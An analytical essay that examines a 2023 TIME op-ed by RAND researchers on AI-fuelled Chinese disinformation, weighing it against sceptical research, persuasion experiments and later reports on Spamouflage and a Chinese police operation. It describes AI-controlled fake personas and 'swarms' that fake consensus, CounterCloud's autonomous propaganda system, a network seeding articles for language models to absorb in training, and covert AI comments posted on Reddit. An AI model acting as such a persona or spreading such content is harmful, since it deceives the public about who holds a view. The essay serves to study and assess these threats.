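# The 2023 Time op-ed by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and William Marcellino on AI-fueled disinformation and China

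## What the op-ed argued, and the RAND research behind it

*The U.S. Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* is an op-ed by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and William Marcellino, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. TIME published it on 5 October 2023, with the words "But China Is" at the end of the headline. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino argue that generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, will let China manipulate social media more cheaply, in greater volume and more believably than it could with human staff alone. They wanted the US government and the platforms to act before the 2024 elections.

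At RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga studied Chinese strategies for social media manipulation, and Marcellino was a senior behavioural scientist working on AI and disinformation. RAND posted the op-ed's opening paragraphs on its website under the title *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023). The op-ed was based on research that the two men and three co-authors had published a month earlier in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (2023), a far longer and more guarded paper.

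### The argument, step by step

The op-ed begins with Li Bicheng, a Chinese military researcher who in 2019 described a network of "intelligent agents," fake online personae controlled by AI that behave realistically enough to make an opinion look widely held. This is usually called astroturfing, the use of inauthentic accounts (those that misrepresent who runs them) to fake a grassroots consensus. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino offer the Chinese Communist Party's handling of COVID-19 as an issue on which the Party might want such a consensus. The example is their own, since Li's article came out in June 2019, before the disease was identified.

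Li matters to the argument because he spent a long career at what the RAND team calls the top information-warfare research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Party. He also has a link to Base 311, the only PLA unit publicly known to specialise in influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to shift a target audience's opinions or behaviour. Base 311 usually targets Taiwan. According to Marcellino and colleagues, one of Li's co-authors in 2019 worked there, and their article appeared soon after Taiwan accused the unit of interfering in its elections through social media. Li now lists a civilian institution, Huaqiao University, as his employer. The RAND team judges that he likely keeps his PLA ties, since he has continued to publish with PLA organisations.

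The op-ed concludes from this that Li's articles are "a harbinger of a coming AI-assisted flood" of Chinese influence operations. One man's publications are limited evidence for such a broad prediction. The RAND paper includes arguably better evidence of intent, which the op-ed leaves out. In 2018, researchers at Base 311, writing under the name of a front organisation, published what looks like a guide to manipulating Facebook. They recommended joining existing communities, chatting harmlessly for a while and bringing in politics later.

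The authors then move from plans to practice. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took down thousands of accounts and Pages belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running network of pro-Beijing inauthentic accounts. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen (2023) linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to the op-ed, more than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of the network's fake accounts, and the network used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to extend its reach and bought about $3,000 of advertising. The authors add that people still seemed to be running it, with marginal real-world results.

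The follower figure is much weaker than it sounds. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023), in *Second Quarter Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's detailed account, counted about 560,000 accounts that followed one or more of the network's 954 Pages. They assessed that the operators had probably acquired those Pages from spammers, with inauthentic followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil already attached. One Page went abruptly from advertising lingerie in Chinese to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan. Meta's team gave no number for the fake followers, but they found that Pages posting mainly in Chinese and English had followers almost exclusively from countries outside the regions that the network was aiming at. Most of the 560,000, and perhaps nearly all, probably came with the purchase. On Instagram, the network had about 870 followers. (The advertising bill was at least $3,500,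 a discrepancy that changes nothing.)

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino write that Western platforms are "already drowning" in this material. DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* reported that Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence, called the pro-China spam campaign the largest known in the world, "though unsuccessful".

Better AI would have solved only some of Spamouflage's problems. Hundreds of its accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, word for word, and a machine-translated cartoon called the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders the "Protection guard". A language model would fix both. But the operators also put headlines on the wrong articles, and in September 2022 they were still announcing Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had happened the month before. Nimmo and colleagues suspected that the operators may simply have been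 filling a production quota. If so, AI-generated text could help them fill it faster without making their posts any more persuasive.

The op-ed also does not mention that its evidence of ambition comes from the military, while Meta's evidence of activity points to the police. Marcellino and colleagues say the PLA is one of many Party and state bodies trying to influence foreign opinion. It is unclear how much can be inferred from a plan in a PLA journal about what a police-linked network will do next.

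As a sign that the change had begun, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino cite Microsoft's report that some China-affiliated actors started using AI-generated images around March 2023, which they write "validates our concerns". Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023) attributed the images to "some suspected" Chinese accounts and found that real users reposted them more often than the awkward artwork of earlier campaigns, even when they had flaws such as a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers. The op-ed omits that finding, though it supports the argument better than the date does. It also omits a reservation in the Microsoft announcement it links to, *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023), which said it "remains to be seen how and when" China would use the technology at scale. Real people were running the more sophisticated accounts that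 Microsoft had found posing as American voters before the 2022 midterms. Microsoft's evidence therefore showed better images, but not yet personae of the kind Li described.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino then cite remarks by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. In January 2019, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that it was necessary to study using AI to gather, produce and distribute news and handle feedback, in order to guide public opinion better. In May 2021, he asked for more compelling propaganda and content tailored to particular audiences. The remarks show that the leadership cares about foreign opinion and likes technology. In the passages the op-ed cites, Xi discusses news and propaganda but does not mention fake accounts.

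The argument is strongest on staffing. Chinese military researchers routinely complain that the PLA has too few people with foreign-language skills and cross-cultural understanding. Marcellino and colleagues explain that translation software had not solved this because a writer in Beijing can't use Google Translate to learn how a sports fan in Pittsburgh talks, and the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, has kept Chinese propagandists from finding out for themselves. A large language model, which can write and converse after training on large amounts of text, has picked up much of this knowledge from that text. This is the basis for the op-ed's central claim that the PLA could now do "something it could never do before": manipulate social media at scale with content at or near human quality.

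Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino start from the premise that generative AI is already everywhere and that universal regulation is unlikely. They recommend that platforms crack down harder on inauthentic accounts and make new ones harder to open, that the government consider tightening its export controls (licensing rules) on the advanced chips used to train large language models, and that platforms and the government work together before the 2024 elections.

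### The messenger and the message

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino argue in the op-ed that AI will make propaganda cheaper, more plentiful and more believable. The RAND paper is more specific about where the improvement lies, and bases its argument on a history divided into three generations.

Generation 1.0 of social media manipulation used simple bots. They posted human-written text around the clock and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot. In generation 2.0, early machine learning gave the bots more natural posting hours, profiles with material scraped from the web, and a limited ability to reply. It also produced deepfakes, such as the 2022 video in which Ukrainian President Zelenskyy appeared to order his troops to surrender. Generation 3.0 uses generative AI.

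Marcellino and colleagues think the real leap in 3.0 is "in the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message", and that better false content, such as a better deepfake, is only an incremental gain. Their example is an online acquaintance who shares your hobby, posts about last week's game, gets the jokes, writes in a regional dialect and puts up pictures of the dog on the living room rug. Now and then this person mentions politics, just enough for you to know where they stand. There are thousands of accounts like this, and the people they portray don't exist. No single post has to contain a lie, because the deception is about how many people hold a view.

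In generation 2.0, operators had to pay for human labour to make accounts convincing, and those who spent less got less convincing ones. The RAND team argues that generative AI largely removes this trade-off between cost and quality. The technology also removes a common reason for getting caught, since investigators have often found networks by noticing the same text in many places. The team estimates that about a hundred labelled examples may be enough to teach an existing language model to imitate a given kind of person.

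They don't expect every tactic to benefit from AI. Paid advertising and crudely edited images may decline because convincing fakes will be cheaper to make. Making memes and manipulating platforms' algorithms may still need human insight. They concede that AI personae work best in short exchanges and that a long conversation may expose them.

Taiwan is their test case. Simplified characters exposed earlier Chinese efforts there, because they are the mainland's script and Taiwanese people write traditional ones. A language model makes that mistake easy to avoid. Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* quoted Beauchamp-Mustafaga as calling Taiwan's 2024 presidential election "logically the next target". The op-ed makes no dated prediction about Taiwan.

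### Li Bicheng's model

The system in Li's 2019 design has five functions. It receives a reading of current public opinion and orders from a command centre, writes posts with a given topic, tone and character, and adjusts its timing and methods as the online discussion shifts. It also publishes the posts in keeping with each persona's habits and coordinates several agents so that they work toward the same goal.

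In 2019, Li complained that bots produced mechanical posts with no regard for personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. Marcellino and colleagues say generative AI solves this problem "elegantly". They are more tentative about timing, delivery and coordination. Language models were beginning to plan and revise their own actions in 2023, and they say this might help.

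The RAND team credits Li with foresight because he described what he wanted before the technology to do it was available. The team believes that Li has "likely helped" the PLA use AI in information warfare, but points to no working system built on his model. His most recent work in their survey, from January 2023, tried to put more emotion into machine-written text using BERT, an older Google language model. The team classes this work as generation 2.0.

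### What a post costs

The op-ed's case on cost is that a content farm pays people for post after post, while the owner of an AI system can "build it once" and let it run. As a formula:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per post × number of posts)

In an illustrative example, human writers would have no fixed cost and would cost $0.07 a post. That is about half a yuan, the supposed rate that gave China's "50 Cent Army" of pro-Party commenters its name. AI would cost $400 to set up and a tenth of a cent per post.

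| Posts | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $70 | $401 |
| 5,800 | $406 | $406 |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $500 |
| 1,000,000 | $70,000 | $1,400 |

AI saves $0.069 per post, so it becomes cheaper than people after roughly 5,800 posts, when the savings cover the $400. At a million posts, it costs a fiftieth as much. Different assumptions would change the break-even point, but AI would very likely still be cheaper for a state that wants millions of posts.

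Neither column includes the cost of getting accounts or attracting readers. Marcellino and colleagues say in one place that getting accounts has never been a great hurdle and in another that accounts may become "the new limiting factor". Both can be true, because once text costs almost nothing, whatever else an operator needs becomes the bottleneck. The cost of attracting readers is harder to estimate. Spamouflage had plenty of text and half a million nominal followers, but almost no real audience.

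Citing *Wired*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino write that a researcher using the alias Nea Paw spent $400 to build "a fully autonomous account that posted across the internet." This is wrong, because the system, CounterCloud, was a closed experiment. It found articles it opposed, wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists and, according to the security firm PGI, posted them to its own sandboxed website. The developer explained in a video that the site was password-protected and that the tweets appeared there but were never sent to Twitter. The developer said that releasing the system was tempting but would have crossed a line. The experiment therefore didn't test whether platforms would detect the accounts or whether the public would believe them.

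The price also needs correcting. According to PGI, CounterCloud took two engineers and $400 a month for two months, not counting the engineers' time. It produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, or 2,100 items a month, at 19 cents each. That is more than the half yuan paid for a comment, though a news article takes much more work. CounterCloud showed that two hobbyists could automate the writing from end to end, which was new in 2023, but it didn't show whether the writing would have worked.

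### "But China Is"

The headline goes further than the article. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino write that China is "primed to adopt" generative AI, which describes interest and opportunity. RAND posted the piece without the half of the title about China. The op-ed offers hardly any evidence for the other half, that the United States isn't ready. Defense One supplied some in its coverage of the RAND paper, noting that X, formerly Twitter, had become worse at finding state-backed manipulation after Elon Musk fired the team that watched for it.

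The op-ed's claim that "China Is" looks even weaker next to the RAND paper. In the text they last updated in May 2023, Marcellino and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence that Beijing was using generative AI to produce and publish social media content. By October, Microsoft's report on images had made this partly out of date. The op-ed mentions the images but not that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino had found no such evidence as recently as May.

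They also judged that the Party's propaganda organs lagged behind overall American capabilities in generative AI. The op-ed presents "AI editorial departments" as a step towards Xi's vision, but according to the paper they were mostly editing video automatically and producing synthetic newsreaders, both generation 2.0. When the search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, its chief executive admitted that its English was weaker than its Chinese, which would make it less useful for impersonating Americans. One article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, described full military use of generative AI as "relatively far away" because of a lack of training data and of trust in systems whose workings are opaque. These limits offer little reassurance, since Chinese operators could use American models instead, though having to rely on them would make it less clear that China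 was ready. People in China had quickly found ways around the block on ChatGPT, and Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online.

Politics may constrain the propagandists more than technology does. To pass for an ordinary American or Taiwanese voter, a persona has to say what such voters say, and some of that will offend the Party. Marcellino and colleagues call it an open question whether the Party and the PLA would permit unorthodox narratives even for use abroad. Covert accounts should have more freedom than state television, yet the evidence they review suggests that covert campaigns still centred on domestic propaganda lines. This matters for the thesis about the messenger because a language model can give personas a local dialect and a dog, but a thousand supposed Pittsburghers who all admired Beijing's policy in Xinjiang would soon seem fake.

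The RAND team cites research in which manipulation campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions. It also reports that foreign researchers found China's attempt to sway Taiwan's 2020 election had minimal influence on the result, though it somewhat worsened political polarisation. The team suspects that such operations do have meaningful effects, partly because the governments running them evidently think so, but admits that "we do not have clarity on how serious the threat is". The op-ed's only comment on effectiveness is the phrase "marginal real-world results", which it applies only to the older campaigns that people ran by hand.

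## The view that AI propaganda changes few minds, and the evidence

Thirteen days after the op-ed appeared, the social scientists Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) published *Misinformation reloaded?*, which took close to the opposite view and argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote about misinformation in general, not China in particular, but addressed the same improvements that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino expected from AI: more content, more convincing content, and content tailored to its audience.

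They respond to the concern about quantity by arguing that misinformation was already free and plentiful online, and that much of it went unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small and very active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most. Extra supply would matter only if people wanted misinformation they couldn't already find, and the three authors see no evidence of that. People also have limited attention, and most give theirs to a handful of mainstream outlets.

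Better quality doesn't help much if few people see the result. Propagandists have been able to make convincing images with Photoshop for decades, but often don't. Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that, because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh it. A language model can tailor a message, but somebody still has to pay to show it to the right person, and tailored political advertising has small effects at best.

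A good argument against the op-ed's case on cost is that cheap text saves a propagandist little if reaching people is the expensive part. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the price of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is a quarter to a half, far smaller than the saving on the writing alone.

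This argument is much weaker against the RAND paper, which predicted that the main gain would come from more believable messengers. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that pose as real people, befriend users and later feed them misinformation only in a footnote, where they call the possibility "entirely speculative" and set it aside. That was a fair description in October 2023, but by setting the possibility aside, they never address RAND's central claim.

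### The 2024 elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

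The best-known case was a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator would have charged more, but hardly enough to deter anyone trying to interfere in a presidential primary.

That reasoning works for a single recording but not for running thousands of personas for months, where the wages add up. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries. It collects known pieces of AI content, so it would not include a network of personas that nobody had noticed.

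Simon and Altay (2025) gathered a wider set of counts in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. In India, researchers who analysed two million WhatsApp messages found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than one percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the year's elections.

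They also cited older research showing that political persuasion has little effect, even when well funded. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If real campaigns achieve so little with that much repetition, fake accounts seem unlikely to do better.

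Simon and Altay say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but leaves room for subtle ones. They sort the common worries into six groups, none of which is fabricated consensus. The nearest is the worry about close relationships between people and AI. They respond that people seldom change their politics much even for a spouse, so an AI friend is unlikely to change someone's politics much either.

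*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the sceptics' preferred explanation for why 2024 was quiet, which is that quality, cost and distribution hold deepfakes back. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If that is right, 2024 is a poor guide to what a foreign covert operation would do, since its operators are beyond the reach of local courts and have no public reputation to lose.

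### Faking a crowd

Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues published the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Science* in January 2026. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to the reactions they get, need little human oversight and work across platforms. Apart from the memory and the range of platforms, this is close to what Li Bicheng sketched in 2019.

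As with RAND's personas, no single post has to be persuasive. Ten strangers who reach the same opinion independently give an observer ten pieces of evidence about it, but if one operator runs all ten accounts, the observer has at most one and can't tell. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could plant the same view in many separate communities, add likes, and create the illusion that most people agree. The sceptics' evidence on advertising doesn't fully answer this argument, because people know that a campaign ad comes from a campaign.

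Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also report that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, apparently so that language models will absorb them in training. Most of their other claims are forecasts. They write that a single adversary "could" operate thousands of personas, that swarms "may" run millions of small tests to see which wording works, and that coordinated doubt "may" make it acceptable to postpone an election. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims that may materialize".

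Schroeder and colleagues write in the article that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence". They cite nothing for this claim, which needs support because their whole reply depends on it. They do cite an experiment on tipping points by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in which small online groups settled on a name for a pictured face and a planted minority then pushed a different one. Once the minority reached about a quarter of the group, the rest tended to switch. But the participants earned money for matching each other, so they had a financial reason to switch that voters don't have for agreeing with strangers about Taiwan.

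People also have to see a fake crowd for it to change their minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose accounts tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI would ease, and note that the agency also aimed to sow distrust. Sceptics would say the problem was the agency's small audience, and that AI doesn't supply a larger one. But personas that join existing communities could reach the people already there, an advantage that a page full of bought followers lacks.

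### What the experiments tested

The early experiments tested whether machine-written propaganda could persuade people at all. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave Americans real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns, or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Among people who read nothing, 24 percent agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions. The researchers gave the 8,221 respondents their reading material, so the study didn't measure whether anyone would have found or finished such an article on their own.

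In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had begun using generative AI. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This supports the op-ed's claim about volume, but the study did not measure how many of the site's actual readers changed their minds.

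The newest models persuade best in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a chat about something non-political.

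| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

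Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage to volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Persuasion correlated more closely with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

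This matters for the RAND scenario because a supposed sports fan from Pittsburgh can't answer every comment with 294 words of statistics. A believable persona would have to give up the long, statistical replies that made the AI exceptional. Without them, the AI would still have argued about as well as a coached champion, which is roughly twice as well as an ordinary person, and content farms don't hire champions. A finding by Argyle and colleagues (2025) also counts against elaborate personas. Neither tailoring the message to its reader nor letting the reader talk back was much more persuasive than a single generic AI message.

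When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An effect of 1.9 points from one quarter-hour chat is still notable, but the hard part is getting people to chat for that long, and the researchers paid these participants to take part.

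In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

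The paper concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. This is the sceptics' best evidence, but the study's conditions differ considerably from astroturfing. Participants used a tool alone and heard from one voice, and the amount of persuasion depended on how often they brought up politics. In a social media feed, a stranger can bring it up for them, though people can scroll past.

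Some findings since 2025 have gone against the sceptics. Simon and Altay hoped that language models might be more persuasive when the facts were on their side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and found that arguing for the truth gave the models no consistent advantage. Persuading people of a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote, so the belief may not spread far. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models are now more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found that they were not.

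AI's ability to persuade is real, but whether it persuades people outside the laboratory is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that a technology this strong, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have left visible traces by now, and that there is no evidence of any. That is a reasonable argument against large effects, but a weaker one against small effects, and weaker still against operations that succeed only if nobody notices them.

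### Measuring perceived consensus

None of the AI experiments above tests astroturfing directly, by varying how many people seem to hold a view. An older experiment, in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, comes closer. The researchers randomly gave some new comments on a news-sharing site a single fake upvote, which raised their final scores by about 25 percent on average. When they gave a fake downvote instead, other users corrected it. The fake upvotes changed how people voted on a comment, but the study didn't measure whether they changed what people thought about the subject.

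In the closest attempt with AI, which ended in scandal, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics of those agents in what its title calls a "discontinued field experiment". Even with complete results, the experiment would have tested only single arguments from apparent strangers, on people who had asked for them. It also showed that such evidence is scarce because experimenters need to deceive online communities, which object to being deceived.

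A better test would use volunteers who agree in advance to some deception and have them use a working social feed for several weeks. Everyone would see the same arguments, but one group would see them from two accounts and another from fifty believable ones. Researchers would then ask participants what share of the public they think holds the view, what they think themselves, and whether they would say so in public, and would ask again six months later.

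If fifty accounts changed people's own opinions clearly more than two did, and the difference lasted, the result would give RAND's argument about the messenger the support it now lacks. If people merely overestimated how popular the view was, the sceptics would be right about persuasion, but the accounts could still do harm, since people who think they are outnumbered may keep quiet and politicians may respond to a majority that doesn't exist. If the number of accounts made no difference on any of the questions, there would be very little reason left to worry about synthetic consensus.

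Even if a study finds that AI propaganda persuades people, the effect on an election also depends on how many voters it reaches. An operation that had the same 1-percentage-point effect as the covert chatbot and reached a tenth of the electorate would change about one mind in a thousand. That could decide a very close election but would be too small to notice in most others.

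## What China has done with generative AI since 2023

The op-ed forecast an "AI-assisted flood" of Chinese influence operations. This forecast combines four separate claims, namely that Chinese operators would adopt generative AI, that they would produce much more with it, that people would respond, and that the PLA would be behind it. There is now plenty of evidence about adoption and engagement, much less about total output, and very little about the PLA.

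### What the authors found next

On 1 February 2024, four months after the op-ed, Beauchamp-Mustafaga told a commission that advises Congress on China that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA was adopting generative AI for influence operations (*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, 2024). He offered three possible reasons: open sources might not show the adoption, the PLA might be slow, or it might have decided that generative AI wasn't worth pursuing. He also noted that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, the branch that included Base 311, had published relatively little on the subject, though they would probably have supported such work.

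He had no doubt that the PLA was interested. Its writers began paying attention to ChatGPT around March 2023, and most applied it to tactics they already had. In an April 2023 article, researchers at a company that supplies the PLA's command systems wrote that bots with personalities and political positions could hold long conversations and "become invisible on the Internet". Others wanted "precision cognitive attacks", meaning messages tailored to the preferences of one person or a small group. The April article also reported that Chinese experts put domestic companies two to three years behind ChatGPT.

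Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued convincingly that the PLA could adopt generative AI whenever it chose, since even the original ChatGPT would meet its basic needs. He also assumed that the PLA was a relatively high performer, partly because investigators so rarely trace operations to it. That is less convincing, since the PLA could just as easily be running few operations as hiding them well.

The actual use he could cite came from elsewhere in the Party-state. The op-ed had treated the AI images that Microsoft found as validation, but he now described them as more likely "early, small-scale experimentation". A stronger example was Shadow Play, a YouTube campaign that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in December 2023. Its operators used AI to make thumbnails and voiceovers for video essays that praised China and criticised the United States, and the institute reported an unusually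 large audience. The campaign is good evidence that AI can help Chinese propaganda spread, but weaker evidence for RAND's theory about believable messengers, because a narrated video essay doesn't depend on viewers mistaking the narrator for a member of their own community.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga had called Taiwan's January 2024 election the logical next target. Taiwanese officials said that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, was making videos with AI voiceovers and fake hosts to attack President Tsai Ing-wen. He told the commission that this validated earlier concerns, but that the videos reportedly got little traction.

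RAND returned to Li Bicheng that October in a 183-page report by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues on how the Chinese military thinks about covert influence. *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), the RAND newsletter that announced the report, described China's results as "limited so far" and said generative AI "could dramatically improve" them. The Washington Times (2024) made the stronger claim that AI tools had already greatly increased the impact of three types of PLA operation.

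### Spamouflage and elections

In September 2024 Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, reported that Spamouflage accounts were posing as American voters. It expected the operators to keep experimenting with generative AI and to build better personas. DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) described the same shift from praising the Party to provoking arguments over divisive American issues. China's Central Propaganda Department had been telling its people to "localize" their material.

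This change loosens the political constraint that Marcellino and colleagues had worried about. A fake American persona that only criticizes the United States doesn't have to defend Beijing's policy in Xinjiang, so the Party has less reason to object to its posts.

Generative AI did not bring Spamouflage much of an audience in 2024, with one exception. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a TikTok video reached 1.5 million views before TikTok removed it. The network's posts rarely become popular, though a view count doesn't measure whether the video changed anyone's mind.

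The second instalment of Graphika's *The #Americans* came out on 30 October 2026, four days before the midterm elections. It covers three sets of accounts on X. The first was a single account with 13,700 followers that had apparently replaced one X removed. In the second, four accounts with a Spamouflage history boosted a conservative persona called Josiah Taylor. The third centred on Coolture, a page about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, which went quiet in 2022 and returned in 2024 with pro-China and divisive American content.

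These accounts show few signs of generative AI. Graphika mentions one AI-generated video. All three sets included posts with full-width punctuation, the wide characters that a Chinese-language keyboard produces, which suggests that people were still typing some of the English by hand. Coolture posted for Donald Trump, against him and in support of the American Communist Party. A language model could have fixed the punctuation and kept the politics consistent, so three years after the op-ed the operators either weren't using one for these tasks or were using it carelessly.

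Most of the engagement came from inside each network, although the first account regularly drew real users too. Darren Linvill, who studies these networks at Clemson University, told the Associated Press there was "no chance" Spamouflage would sway any real political conversation. In Tang's (2026) story, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, he said the network is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans".

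Coolture stands out because whoever took it over also got its existing audience. A Russian example in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much that can matter. Someone asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. Since both tweets came from the same prompt, the difference in views was almost certainly due to the accounts.

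Spamouflage has also targeted much smaller electorates. Tibetans in exile elect their own leader and parliament, and Graphika found a bilingual Spamouflage campaign about their 2026 vote that used AI to increase its output. According to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026), the leader, Penpa Tsering, a vocal critic of Beijing, won a second term anyway.

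### A police operation from the inside

Outside investigators usually have to guess what operators intended. In February 2026 OpenAI had better evidence, because a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had been using ChatGPT to polish internal status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations".

In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan included negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents, and posts about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user came back with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

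OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag in the report and found memes on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no engagement. The operators' hashtag was an awkward Japanese phrase, and a more idiomatic version appeared in November. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

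According to one report, the operation had 300 operators in the user's province alone, and according to others, there were equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms, and experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download and run. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork.

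The operation adopted AI to help several hundred people do their jobs, not to run by itself as the op-ed described. In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 percent, got more than 300 shares or comments. This engagement figure is fairly credible, because an official reporting to superiors has much more reason to exaggerate success than to understate it. The number of posts was also modest, since CounterCloud, an experiment by two engineers in 2023, would have produced as many in two years.

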